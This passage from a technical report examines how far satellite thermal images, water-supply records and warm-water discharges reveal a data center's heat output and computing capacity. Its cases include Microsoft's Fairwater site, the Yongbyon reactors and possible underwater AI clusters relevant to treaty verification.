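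The preprint's graph shows the temperature rising suddenly when a data center opens and then staying level. Masley concedes that his explanation does not account for this. Builders clear the land and put up the roof well before opening, so warming from construction should be gradual. He first suggested that roofs and car parks might be built last, but withdrew the suggestion after readers who knew more about architecture objected.

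Server heat is also a poor explanation for the jump in temperature, because owners usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. Masley also notes that the temperature rise varies much less between sites than power use does.

The preprint's figures make the jump harder to explain. In the opening month, the average rise was 2.03 °C compared with the previous 12 months and 2.12 °C compared with the previous 120 months. If a finished building had warmed the site by 2 °C six months before opening, the 12-month baseline would include six warm months, and the measured rise would be only 1 °C. The nearly equal results imply that almost all the warming occurred in the opening month.

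Masley suspects that the opening dates in the database are imprecise. Imprecise dates should blur the jump, because the warming would come before the recorded date at some sites and after it at others. A sharp jump in the average across thousands of sites with uncertain dates suggests a problem in how the researchers processed the data.

The smallest reported change, a rise of 0.3 °C, supports the same conclusion. Weather alone makes many months cooler than a site's five-year average, even after a seasonal correction. Among thousands of data centers, some should therefore have opened in an unusually cool month and shown a fall in temperature. The removal of outliers might explain why none was reported, but the preprint does not describe that step in enough detail to tell.

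### Separating construction from operation

A better design would measure each site before construction, after the building is complete but before the servers start, and again when they are running. It would also measure nearby control sites to remove changes in the weather:

Effect of operation = change at the site after start-up − change at the control site over the same period

Suppose a site averages 18 °C as farmland, 20 °C as an empty building and 20.3 °C with its servers running. Over the same period, a nearby field warms from 18 °C to 18.2 °C and then 18.4 °C. After subtracting the field's warming, construction warmed the site by 1.8 °C and operation by 0.1 °C. Comparing only the first and last measurements would give a rise of 1.9 °C without showing that construction caused nearly all of it.

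A study led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation came closer to this design. The publisher's announcement, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), describes 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centers near Tokyo and control sites. Daytime land temperatures fell by 1.8 to 2.2 °C after a data center opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced.

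At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, the temperature directly over the facilities hardly changed. Across the whole cluster, which is several kilometres wide, the warming was less than 0.3 °C. In tests in dry and continental climates, night-time warming appeared during construction, before anyone had installed the servers. The regional warming claimed in the preprint would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release, according to the study's calculations.

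These results support the objection to the waste-heat explanation but also weaken Masley's alternative. He assumed that a new building is much hotter than the grass it replaces, yet the roofs near Tokyo were cooler than the former fields. Construction can therefore warm or cool a site, depending on the roof and what was there before.

Reflected sunlight is a more likely explanation than an incorrect emissivity for the new roofs. An incorrect emissivity could also make the roofs look cooler than they are, but it would do so at night as well as by day, and the night-time change over the buildings was negligible.

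The study's sample is small. Its clearest evidence comes from a single building whose construction and operating periods the researchers could separate, according to Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a partisan account that favors the study's conclusion. Even so, the energy calculation applies to any site, so warming kilometres away is a poor basis for finding data centers. Free thermal maps may help locate new construction, but Sentinel-2 images already do this with pixels a tenth as wide as Landsat's thermal pixels.

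### Warm air downwind

Residents feel the air temperature, which can rise near a data center even if the ground temperature does not. Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) reports that a field study in Phoenix, Arizona, found air up to 2.2 °C warmer in neighborhoods downwind of data centers and detected the effect up to 500 metres away. The Tokyo study gives a lower figure, under 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates.

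A simple calculation shows that effects of this size are physically possible. A stream of air 500 metres wide and 50 metres deep, moving at 3 metres a second, carries 75,000 cubic metres of air a second. If the heat from a 100 MW site mixed into that stream, it would warm the air by about 1.1 °C. Farther downwind, the heat spreads through more air, so the warming shrinks. On a still night, the warm air may stay in a shallower layer and the effect may be larger.

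The same question has come up in Slough, a town near London with a large cluster of data centers. Judge reports that residents complained of hotspots above 36 °C during a heatwave in June 2026. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported that researchers thought people there were probably feeling the data centers' heat. A high reading during a heatwave is weak evidence of this by itself, since places without data centers were also hot.

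A satellite would have difficulty detecting this warming because the air is nearly transparent to its camera. Thermometers upwind and downwind of the site could measure it directly. An inspector who also knew the wind speed and the depth of the warm layer could roughly estimate the heat output in megawatts. The inspector would need access to land within a few hundred metres of the building, and the results would be unreliable if a nearby road, factory or power station also warmed the air.

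## Inferring water use

A site that cools by evaporation has to replace the water it loses, so analysts can use its water supply as another check on how much heat it releases. High water use at a cooling plant is good evidence of a large heat load, but a site that uses little water may still have a large one, because some of the largest AI sites evaporate almost nothing.

### The evaporation calculation

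Turning a kilogram of warm water into vapor takes about 2.43 megajoules, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 3,600 megajoules:

3,600 / 2.43 ≈ 1,480 kg of water per MWh, or about 1.5 m³

A site that releases 100 MW of heat around the clock gives off 2,400 MWh a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would take about 3,550 cubic metres of water, or 0.94 million US gallons.

The vapor leaves its dissolved salts behind in the tower. Operators therefore drain some of the salty water, which engineers call blowdown, and replace it with fresh water:

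Water supplied = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

C is the salt concentration in the tower divided by that in the fresh water. If C is 4, the 100 MW site needs about 4,730 cubic metres of water a day, of which 1,180 are drained. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* puts data centers' water consumption at 70 to 90% of the water they take in, which corresponds to C between about 3.3 and 10. The water model in *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for scheduling computing work across data centers, also includes drift, the droplets that the air carries away. Drift is a much smaller loss in a modern tower.

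Towers usually evaporate less than the full amount because they also warm the air. If each kilogram of air warms by 10 °C and picks up 10 grams of vapor, evaporation removes about 70% of the heat, which takes 2,500 cubic metres of water a day at 100 MW. On a hot, dry afternoon, air can enter at 40 °C and leave at 30 °C. The air then heats the water, and evaporation must remove that heat as well as the servers'. Chiller compressors also add to the total heat.

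*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that 100 MW of IT power with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day (1,900 to 9,500 cubic metres), and possibly more than 5 million in hot climates. The highest figure is about five times the evaporation calculated above, so it must include a lot of drained water or spare capacity. Operators often request more water than they expect to use, in case there is extreme heat or the load grows.

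In 2024, 12 companies' annual averages for water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Removing all the heat from the servers by evaporation would consume 1.48 litres per kilowatt-hour. Each average covers a whole company, which may have both dry and evaporative sites.

### Signs of water in images

| Feature | What an image can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
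| Cooling towers | The site can evaporate water | No reading of the flow |
| White plume | A tower is releasing moist air | Often absent in hot, dry weather, when evaporation is highest |
| Intake and pump house | The site may draw from a river, lake or sea | The pumps may be idle or serve another user |
| Outfall | The site may return water | No measure of how much has evaporated |
| Pond or tank | Stored water, and its area | Depth and refill rate unknown; it may hold rainwater or water for fighting fires |
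| Treatment plant | The site may clean its own supply or wastewater | Small units fit indoors |
| Falling reservoir | The region is losing stored water | Many users, weather and evaporation share the blame |

A pond of one hectare, 3 metres deep, would hold 30,000 cubic metres, enough for about eight days of full evaporation at 100 MW. A reservoir gives a weaker signal. Taking 3,550 cubic metres a day from a reservoir of one square kilometre lowers it by 3.6 millimetres a day, less than the summer sun can evaporate. After 100 days, the withdrawals would have lowered the reservoir by 36 centimetres. On a bank that rises 1 metre in 20, that would move the shoreline about 7 metres, less than the width of one Sentinel-2 pixel.

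Most data centers use a public water supply, so they have no intake of their own to find in images. Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, put the share at 97% in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026). The connection to the public supply is easy to miss because a pipe less than 20 centimetres wide can carry 3,550 cubic metres a day at an ordinary flow speed. An old image may show the trench for the pipe, but no image shows the flow in a buried pipe, or whether the town takes its water from a lake, wells or treated sewage. In *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*, Koomey combined satellite images with utility bills, contracts and news reports to work out which sites used treated sewage.

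### Measuring evaporation from space

Satellites already help farmers and water managers estimate evaporation from fields. One common method calculates it as the energy left over at the surface:

Heat used in evaporation = net radiation − heat into the ground − heat into the air

Net radiation is the sunlight and infrared that the surface absorbs minus the infrared it emits. A field that stays cool in strong sun is probably evaporating a lot of water.

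The formula fails at a cooling tower because most of the tower's energy arrives as heat in piped water. An irrigated field might lose 7 millimetres of water on a summer day, or 70 cubic metres from a 100-metre Landsat pixel. A 100 MW cooling plant in the same pixel could evaporate 3,550 cubic metres in a day, equal to a layer 355 millimetres deep. Sunlight could not supply enough energy to evaporate that much water, so a method built for farmland would miss about 98% of the evaporation.

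Measuring the vapor directly would also be difficult. The plant would release about 41 kilograms of vapor a second. In a wind of 3 metres a second, spread across a strip 500 metres wide, this would add 27 grams above each square metre of ground. The atmosphere typically already holds 10 to 40 kilograms over the same area, and the amount changes with the weather.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried either approach on a tower with a water meter. In *A Methodology to Estimate Water Demand for Thermal Power Plants*, written for the World Resources Institute, Luo, Krishnaswami and Li (2018) tested a simpler method on 200 American power plants. They used free satellite images to identify each plant's type of cooling, then applied a typical water-use factor. They reported 90% precision in identifying the cooling technology but only 69% in estimating water demand. The method would probably be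 harder to apply to data centers, because data on electricity generation are widely available for power plants, while a data center's electricity consumption is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

### The water record at Fairwater

Water records can correct a misreading of an image, as at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for 1.5 GW of cooling towers. PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin* lists 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, which is slightly larger than the tower fans at Google's Omaha site.

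The published description could also have misled an analyst. It calls the plant a "water-cooled chiller plant", a term that normally implies cooling towers.

The city of Racine, which supplies water to the site, released projections of the site's water use in September 2025. The first phase would take up to 234,000 gallons a day and return about 81,000 as wastewater, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, which lets readers compare the projections with the water that cooling towers would need.

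| Case | Cubic metres a day | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation from towers removing 1.5 GW | 53,300 | 14.1 million |
| Evaporation to remove 369 MW | 13,100 | 3.5 million |
| Projected peak supply, first phase | 886 | 234,000 |
| Projected peak supply minus wastewater | 579 | 153,000 |

The whole Racine utility pumped an average of 15.6 million gallons of water a day in 2025, according to *2025 Report on Water Diversion* (Islam, Hartzog and colleagues, 2026). Towers removing 1.5 GW of heat would have evaporated almost that much each day. The projected supply is too small even for the first building. If the first phase also includes the second building, which Epoch AI expects to double the site's power, the gap is twice as large.

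Evaporating the 153,000 gallons that do not return as wastewater could remove about 16 MW of heat, averaged over the day. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* reports that more than 90% of the facility has closed-loop liquid cooling and that the rest uses outside air, with water only on the hottest days. A tenth of 369 MW is 37 MW, so the projection is consistent with evaporative cooling of the air-cooled part for less than half the day.

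The first phase is projected to use 2.8 million gallons of water a year, equal to only 12 days at the peak rate. About 2 million gallons of that would return as wastewater. The remaining 0.8 million is less than a quarter of what the first building would evaporate in one day if it had cooling towers. Anyone who inferred the site's size from its annual water use would greatly underestimate it.

The record shows that Fairwater releases nearly all its heat without evaporation, but it is not enough to confirm the 369 MW figure, because a dry-cooled site half or twice that size could use a similar amount of water.

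### Reading and obtaining water records

Official figures can seem to conflict because they cover different parts of a site. Racine projects that the whole Fairwater campus will use 702,000 gallons on its peak day and 8.4 million a year. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an official at the state's Department of Natural Resources gave Microsoft's figures as 468,000 gallons on the hottest days and an average of about 15,000 a day. Subtracting the first phase from the campus total gives the same peak and an average of about 15,300. The state's figures therefore probably leave out the first phase, which is outside the area where Racine needs special permission to divert Lake Michigan water.

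These are projections rather than meter readings. Islam and colleagues report metered water use for the diversion area, but its only permanent customer in 2025 was the manufacturer Foxconn. Foxconn used 3.4 million gallons in September but only about 0.5 million in December. The utility attributes much of the summer use to landscaping, though an analyst could easily take the pattern for summer cooling.

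Wastewater meters can also be unreliable. Foxconn's meters recorded 12.1 million gallons for the year, while a downstream meter that measures the whole area's wastewater recorded only 9.2 million. The utility notes that low flows are hard to measure in a large pipe, which could also be a problem at a data center that discharges little water for most of the year.

Racine released the Fairwater projections only after environmental groups had waited 210 days and filed a lawsuit. The City of Racine (2025) attributed the delay to a review of its contractual obligations. Microsoft had asked for certain documents to be treated as trade secrets but later withdrew the request. In March 2026, it announced an end to its nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

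In the United States, a data center on public supply generally buys its water from a utility and needs no withdrawal permit of its own. UW–Madison Extension (2026) found no national or regional database of the industry's water supply or wastewater, so a researcher would have to send requests to many utilities. A few utilities publish more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* uses an Iowa water utility's monthly reports on its 20 largest customers. A data center was the largest customer in both 2024 and 2025.

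### Trading water for electricity

Dry cooling saves water but usually needs more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports technology companies' claim that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones. A saving that large is hard to believe as a yearly average for modern sites, because if an evaporative site with a PUE of 1.1 used 30% less electricity than a dry one, the dry site's PUE would be 1.57.

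The difference was smaller between two data centers in Nevada belonging to the same company. The one with mainly non-evaporative cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the other. For a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.1 with evaporative cooling, this would mean an extra 7 to 11 MW.

Power plants may need water to generate that extra electricity. According to Masanet, the common types of plant, excluding hydroelectric dams, consume between zero and just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At 5 litres, an extra 11 MW would consume about 1,300 cubic metres a day, much less than the 3,550 needed to remove 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) notes that the power plant may draw on a different river basin, where someone observing the data center would not think to look.

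The trade-off is weaker for AI chips that accept warm coolant, so water use will become a poorer guide to computing capacity if more sites adopt these chips.

A closed loop still needs water to fill it. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop at a site with 100 MW of IT power holds 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, less than the site would use in half a day if it removed all its heat by evaporation. Microsoft expects to replace the water in Fairwater's loop about every six years, according to The Daily Reporter (2026).

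*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a data center in Indiana that has a closed loop but has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in hot weather. The site appears to be Meta's campus in Lebanon. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that expanding the water system there will take about six years. The reservation is more than 11 times the projected peak for the whole Fairwater campus.

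### Seasons and peak demand

A site that uses water only in hot weather can use almost no cooling water in winter, even with every server running. Microsoft told Wisconsin Public Radio that its Mount Pleasant site would use cooling water only from May to September. Dry coolers with evaporative assistance typically need water for 5 to 15% of the year, and up to 40% in hotter climates.

How much a data center's water use varies from month to month depends on its cooling equipment. At the Iowa data center, which uses evaporative assistance, water use in the highest month was 4.3 times the monthly average. At a Phoenix data center with cooling towers and a nearly constant computing load, the highest month's water use per unit of IT energy was 1.46 times the average. Monthly water bills can help an analyst distinguish the two kinds of cooling, as long as landscaping or construction does not account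 for the summer rise.

Water utilities have to build enough capacity for the hottest days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that American data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they keep using as much water per unit of computing energy as in 2024. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per unit of computing energy fell by 10% a year, the data centers would need 227 to 604 million. Over all of 2030, they would account for only 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw.

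The burden on local water supplies varies widely between sites, which a national total does not show. Akinade and colleagues compared the peak evaporative demand of ten American sites with the amount their water utilities could deliver in a day, and found that demand ranged from 0.2% to 134% of that amount. A site near the top of that range would probably leave records of new pipes, pumps or treatment works, while one near the bottom might not stand out from the utility's other customers.

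### How far estimates differ

Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data center water use and proposed 14 best practices, including defining "water use" precisely and choosing figures that match the site's climate and cooling system. Many of the studies did not justify their assumptions well or explain how they counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. The counting method alone can change the estimated water use of American hydropower from 4.3 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour.

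In a worked example for the United States in 2030, Masanet combined high and low assumptions from published studies. Total water consumption, including that of power plants, differed by a factor of about 24. On-site consumption was 1.5 trillion litres in the high case and 66 billion litres in the low case. The high case assumed about twice as much IT energy as the low case, and 2.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.22.

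The same uncertainty affects an analyst who estimates computing power from a water bill. A site that consumes 3,550 cubic metres a day would have an average IT power of about 59 MW if it used 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and about 670 MW if it used 0.22. Identifying the cooling equipment in an image can rule out much of that range, but the analyst also needs to know how many hours the equipment used water.

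## Sites that put their heat into rivers or the sea

Counting fans and estimating evaporation are of little use at a data center with once-through cooling, which returns its warmed water to a river, a lake or the sea. An observer can still look for the warm water, the intake and the power supply.

### Flow and temperature

At 4.19 megajoules per cubic metre per degree, a site that releases 200 MW and warms its water by 10 °C needs:

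200 / (4.19 × 10) ≈ 4.8 m³ per second

That flow is about 412,000 cubic metres a day, 58 times what cooling towers would evaporate to remove the same heat. A single pipe 1.75 metres across could still carry it at 2 metres a second, and an operator can bury such a pipe and put its mouth underwater.

If the warm water mixed completely into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second, the river would warm by about 0.5 °C:

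200 / (4.19 × 100) ≈ 0.48 °C

A stream flowing at 20 cubic metres a second would warm by 2.4 °C, and a large river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres a second would warm by only 0.05 °C. The operator could pump twice as much water and warm it by 5 °C instead of 10 °C. This would make the outfall less conspicuous, but the river would be just as warm once the water had fully mixed, because the site would release the same amount of heat.

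An analyst who knows the flow, perhaps from a discharge permit, can use the temperature difference between the intake and the outfall to calculate the heat discharged. *Discharge water temperature assessment of thermal power plant using remote sensing techniques* used Landsat 8 to measure this difference at a power plant in Gujarat, India, which must keep its discharge within 7 °C of the surrounding sea. At a flow of 4.8 cubic metres a second, an error of 1 °C changes the estimate by 20 MW, or a tenth of the heat from the 200 MW site. But a channel 5 metres wide and 1 metre deep could carry that flow, and it would be only a twentieth as wide as a Landsat thermal pixel.

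### When warm water shows at the surface

A thermal camera records only the top fraction of a millimetre of water, so the depth of the outfall matters as much as the amount of heat. Warm water is less dense than cold water, so it spreads out in a thin layer if the operator releases it gently at the surface of a calm lake. In a day, the 200 MW site would produce enough warm water to cover 0.41 square kilometres, or about 41 Landsat pixels, to a depth of 1 metre. A thermal image published by NASA shows a bright plume of this kind in the cooling pond of the Braidwood nuclear plant in Illinois.

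A deep outfall with many nozzles mixes the warm water with cold water before it can rise. If the discharge is 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water, mixing one part discharge with 19 parts surrounding water produces a mixture only 0.5 °C warmer than the surroundings.

In summer, a lake or sea is often stratified, with a warm layer floating on a colder one. Suppose the surface is at 18 °C, the bottom is at 12 °C and the discharge leaves a pipe on the bottom at 22 °C. The discharge starts to rise, but mixing with four times its volume of bottom water cools it to 14 °C. It is then denser than the surface layer, so it stops underneath and the camera does not detect it.

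A deep intake can have the same effect. Water that enters at 8 °C and warms by 10 °C comes out at 18 °C, the same temperature as the surface in this example. Winter is a better time to look for a discharge because the layers usually mix and the surface is cold.

The sun also warms shallow water unevenly, so *Remote sensing of power station thermal discharges* separates the background heat from the station's buoyant plume. Wind and tides move the plume as well. Satellite images of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, from the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*, show that the plant's warm water can drift back to its intake.

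### The plume at Younggwang

The best-known satellite record of a warm-water plume comes from the Younggwang nuclear power station on the west coast of South Korea. *Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination* (Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2006) used thermal images from 1985 to 2003 and detected the plume 70 to 100 kilometres south of the outfall in summer and 50 to 70 kilometres to the northwest in winter. The plume was about 2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea in summer and 2 to 4 °C in winter.

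The station's 5,900 MW is its electrical output. Nuclear plants release roughly two units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the sea received about 12,000 MW of heat, about 60 times as much as it would from a 200 MW data center.

Even 12,000 MW of heat can warm only a limited area. In a moderate wind, a water surface loses about 40 watts per square metre for each degree Celsius above its normal temperature, more than dry land does, because water also evaporates. At that rate, that much heat could keep 150 square kilometres of sea 2 °C warmer than normal. A plume that warm and 100 kilometres long could average at most 1.5 kilometres wide, unless something else was also heating the water.

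During the rising tide, water over the tidal flats was 5.4 to 8.5 °C warmer than water offshore. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the falling tide may have carried some of this sun-warmed water out to sea. The sun may therefore have warmed the far end of the plume as much as the reactors did.

By the same calculation, a 200 MW site could keep 2.5 square kilometres 2 °C warmer, or 17 square kilometres 0.3 °C warmer. The larger area covers many Landsat pixels, but a 0.3 °C difference is easy to confuse with natural variation.

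### Reactor discharges at Yongbyon

The heat output of North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon is closer to a data center's. The complex has two working reactors on the Kuryong River. The older one is called the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output and releases roughly 20 to 25 MW of heat. The newer light water reactor has a nominal thermal power of 100 MW, according to *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025). Open Nuclear Network's *Nuclear Safety Under Strain* (2026) reports that both reactors draw cooling water from a shared reservoir but have separate pump houses.

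Free thermal images can show these discharges. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021), published by Beyond Parallel, a project of an American think tank, found river water up to 4 °C warmer near the outlet of Yongbyon's older reactor. The contrast was clearest in an image taken at night, when the land had cooled but the river had not.

In a later test, this method often failed. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other evidence of when the reactors were running. Heat patterns over the reactors or in the river were strong in eight months but weak in seven others when at least one reactor was running. In February 2023, no pattern was distinguishable over the older reactor, although an ordinary satellite image taken three days earlier showed water leaving its pipe.

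The analysts found no strong pattern while the reactors were known to be off, and concluded that a strong pattern is a reliable sign of operation. However, they describe only three images from such periods. Even if half of all such images showed a strong pattern, there would be a one in eight chance that none of the three did. In January 2022, a warm patch in the river south of the reactors looked like discharged heat but was probably sand and rock that the sun had heated in shallow water.

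*Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) measured the temperature difference between the light water reactor's intake and outflow in five spring images.

| Discharge | Images | Outflow minus intake |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in an ordinary image | 2 | 2.19 to 2.79 °C |
| Not visible, or estimated to be absent | 3 | 0.45 to 1.40 °C |

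The reported error of ±2.2 °C is almost as big as the larger temperature differences. It is probably an overestimate, because it adds the full error at each point even though haze or humidity affects two nearby points about equally. But with five images, the two discharge days would be the warmest by chance one time in ten. The Landsat pixels may also have included some riverbank.

The IAEA (2023), the United Nations' nuclear agency, followed the same reactor as it started up. It had observed a strong outflow of water since mid-October 2023, and later observations indicated that the water was warm. The agency took this as a sign that the reactor had achieved a chain reaction, but said it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

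In cold weather, an ordinary image may be enough to show a warm discharge. In early 2022, Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* found a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river. Burkhard and Bridges used visible outflow to follow a shutdown of the light water reactor in 2025. Outflow was last seen before the break on 8 August, some returned on 13 November, and it was steady from 24 November. By 5 December, the snow around the outlet had melted.

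The river continued to show signs of activity when the older reactor's building did not. After North Korea renovated the building in 2025, its surface measured −5 to −6 °C in a December Landsat image, while the river was at 0 to −1 °C. In Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the analyst Bruce Songhak Chung attributes the building's low temperature to thermal cladding and leaves open whether the purpose was concealment or saving energy. The comparison with the river is weak evidence of either purpose, because a river cannot get much colder than 0 °C and a well-insulated wall can be as cold as the air. A new metal roof could also look colder than it is. But cladding does not reduce the heat that the cooling system puts into the river.

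Yongbyon is still easier to monitor than an unknown data center. Analysts know where the pipes are, the river is small, and the reactors sometimes stop, so analysts can compare the water when they are running and when they are not. They also have decades of other intelligence about the site. At an unfamiliar riverside building, a warm outflow would show only that something inside was producing heat, and a factory or power station could also produce a warm outflow.

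### Data centers that use lakes and the sea

Google's data center in Hamina, Finland, occupies a former paper mill and takes in seawater through the mill's old tunnel. Google mixes the warmed water with fresh seawater before releasing it, which makes the plume cooler but larger. Because the tunnel already existed, images of the data center's construction would not show workers laying an intake pipe.

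A data center on Front Street in Toronto is connected to a cooling network that draws cold water from deep in Lake Ontario. After absorbing heat, the water goes into the city's drinking supply, so the data center has no warm outfall of its own visible from above.

A few companies have put the servers themselves in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reviews these projects, mostly from company statements and press reports.

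| Project | Operation | Depth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, phase 1, California | August to December 2015 | 11 m | One rack |
| Microsoft's Natick, phase 2, Orkney | June 2018 to July 2020 | 36 m | 0.24 MW |
| Highlander, Hainan | First commercial module in 2023, second in 2025 | 35 m | Unclear |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Since May 2026 | Partly above water | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

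The second Natick capsule was a steel cylinder about 12 metres long, filled with dry nitrogen and holding 864 servers. A cable from the shore supplied power and data. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander is the only one now operating underwater data centers commercially, and it hopes to expand the Hainan site to 100 modules. Its Shanghai facility gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm.

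Other plans are less advanced. The American company Subsea Cloud has announced two projects, but Teague and colleagues could not independently verify that it was operating any data centers. NetworkOcean planned a half-megawatt test in San Francisco Bay, but two state agencies pointed out that the company lacked permits.

None of these sites would be easy to find by its heat. If a current of 0.1 metres a second carried away the heat from the second Natick capsule in a stream 12 metres wide and 10 metres deep, the water would warm by about 0.005 °C.

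### A large cluster on the seabed

Anyone verifying an AI agreement would need to know whether a government could hide a far larger cluster underwater. Teague and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they expect to draw 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, it would need 75 to 100 capsules, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares if their centers were 15 to 30 metres apart. No one has independently verified a fully underwater 2 MW capsule, and using 1 MW capsules would double the area.

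To estimate the warming, they treated the current as a slab of water that passes over the cluster and absorbs all its heat:

Temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

The heat capacity is about 4.0 megajoules per cubic metre per degree for seawater and 4.18 for fresh water.

| Input | Open coast | Calm water, fully mixed | Calm water, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
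| Heat | 200 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Current speed | 0.17 m/s | 0.005 m/s | 0.005 m/s |
| Cluster width | 100 m | 300 m | 300 m |
| Mixing depth | 10 m | 35 m | 10 m |
| Temperature rise | 0.3 °C | 0.7 °C | 2.4 °C |

For the open coast, the study assumes that warming of up to 0.3 °C could pass for natural variation, and calculates that a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming to that limit. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the study expects most seabed clusters to escape thermal detection. In a sheltered inlet or a lake, the water would warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, and the study concludes that an operator would have to avoid such places to escape detection.

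### Depth, mixing and width

The 2.4 °C result does not fit capsules at 35 metres. When the water separates into layers in summer, capsules at that depth would release their heat into the cold lower layer. If that layer were 25 metres deep, 150 MW would warm it by about 1 °C. The heat would tend to stay below any surface layer more than 1 °C warmer, which is common in summer. The surface could warm by 2.4 °C if the capsules were in the top 10 metres or the warm water broke through into the surface layer.

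The formula also leaves out sideways spreading. A layer of water 10 metres thick and 1 °C warmer than the water around it is lighter, so it spreads at roughly 0.1 metres a second, about 20 times as fast as the current assumed for calm water. The warm patch would therefore be much wider than the cluster, and fainter. With a surface heat loss of 40 watts per square metre per degree, 150 MW could keep about 12 square kilometres of water 0.3 °C warmer. In a small lake this might be the whole surface, so the analyst would have to compare the lake with others nearby.

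The warming is inversely proportional to the width of the cluster. In calm, fully mixed water, the densest layout of 75 capsules would be about 130 metres wide and warm the water by 1.6 °C. Placed 30 metres apart in a single row across the current, the same capsules would span 2.25 kilometres and warm it by 0.09 °C. The usual links between racks and their first switches reach only about 50 metres, so the operator would need longer-range optics between capsules.

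Newer chips produce less heat for the same computing capacity. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site, chips expected in 2026 would need about 71 MW to match 100,000 H100s, and chips expected in mid-2028 would need about 20 MW. At 20 MW, the temperature rise in calm water would be 0.09 °C instead of 0.7 °C. A government that waited two years could hide the same computing capacity more easily, or hide several times as much while releasing the same heat.

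Some of the assumptions may understate the chance of detection. Tidal currents almost stop when the tide turns. If the heat rose into the top 10 metres of water over the cluster, 200 MW would warm that layer by 0.1 to 0.5 °C in half an hour of still water, depending on the layout. A satellite would have to pass over at about that time to detect the warming.

The 0.3 °C threshold is also a rough guide, because it comes from how sea temperature varies over time in the calmer ocean basins. An analyst would instead look for a patch warmer than the water beside it in the same image. If this difference normally varied by 0.3 °C from image to image, averaging 25 images would reduce the random error to 0.06 °C. But a plume that moves with the tide would blur in the average.

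### Whether sharper thermal images would help

Teague and colleagues argue that HotSat-2's 3.5-metre pixels do not solve the problem, because its camera works in the mid-wave infrared band. Measuring the true temperature of the sea requires two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 micrometres. Water vapor affects the two channels differently, so comparing them makes it possible to correct for the vapor.

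This is a good reason to distrust HotSat-2's absolute sea temperatures, but an analyst needs only a temperature difference within one image to find a plume. HotSat-1, an earlier satellite with the same type of camera, could show one. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) reports that it recorded little heat at Yongbyon on 28 October 2023, then warm discharge from one pumping station on 23 November and from two outflow points on 6 December. SatVu is describing its own product, though the IAEA also reported warm water at Yongbyon in 2023.

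The Yongbyon discharge was much easier to detect than a seabed cluster's would be, because warm water ran from a pipe into a small river. Smaller pixels help with a narrow stream like that. Heat from the seabed would probably have spread over hundreds of metres by the time it reached the surface, and Landsat can already resolve an area that size. The difficulty would be distinguishing a warming of a few tenths of a degree from natural variation, and smaller pixels do little to help.

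### Sound, ships and cables

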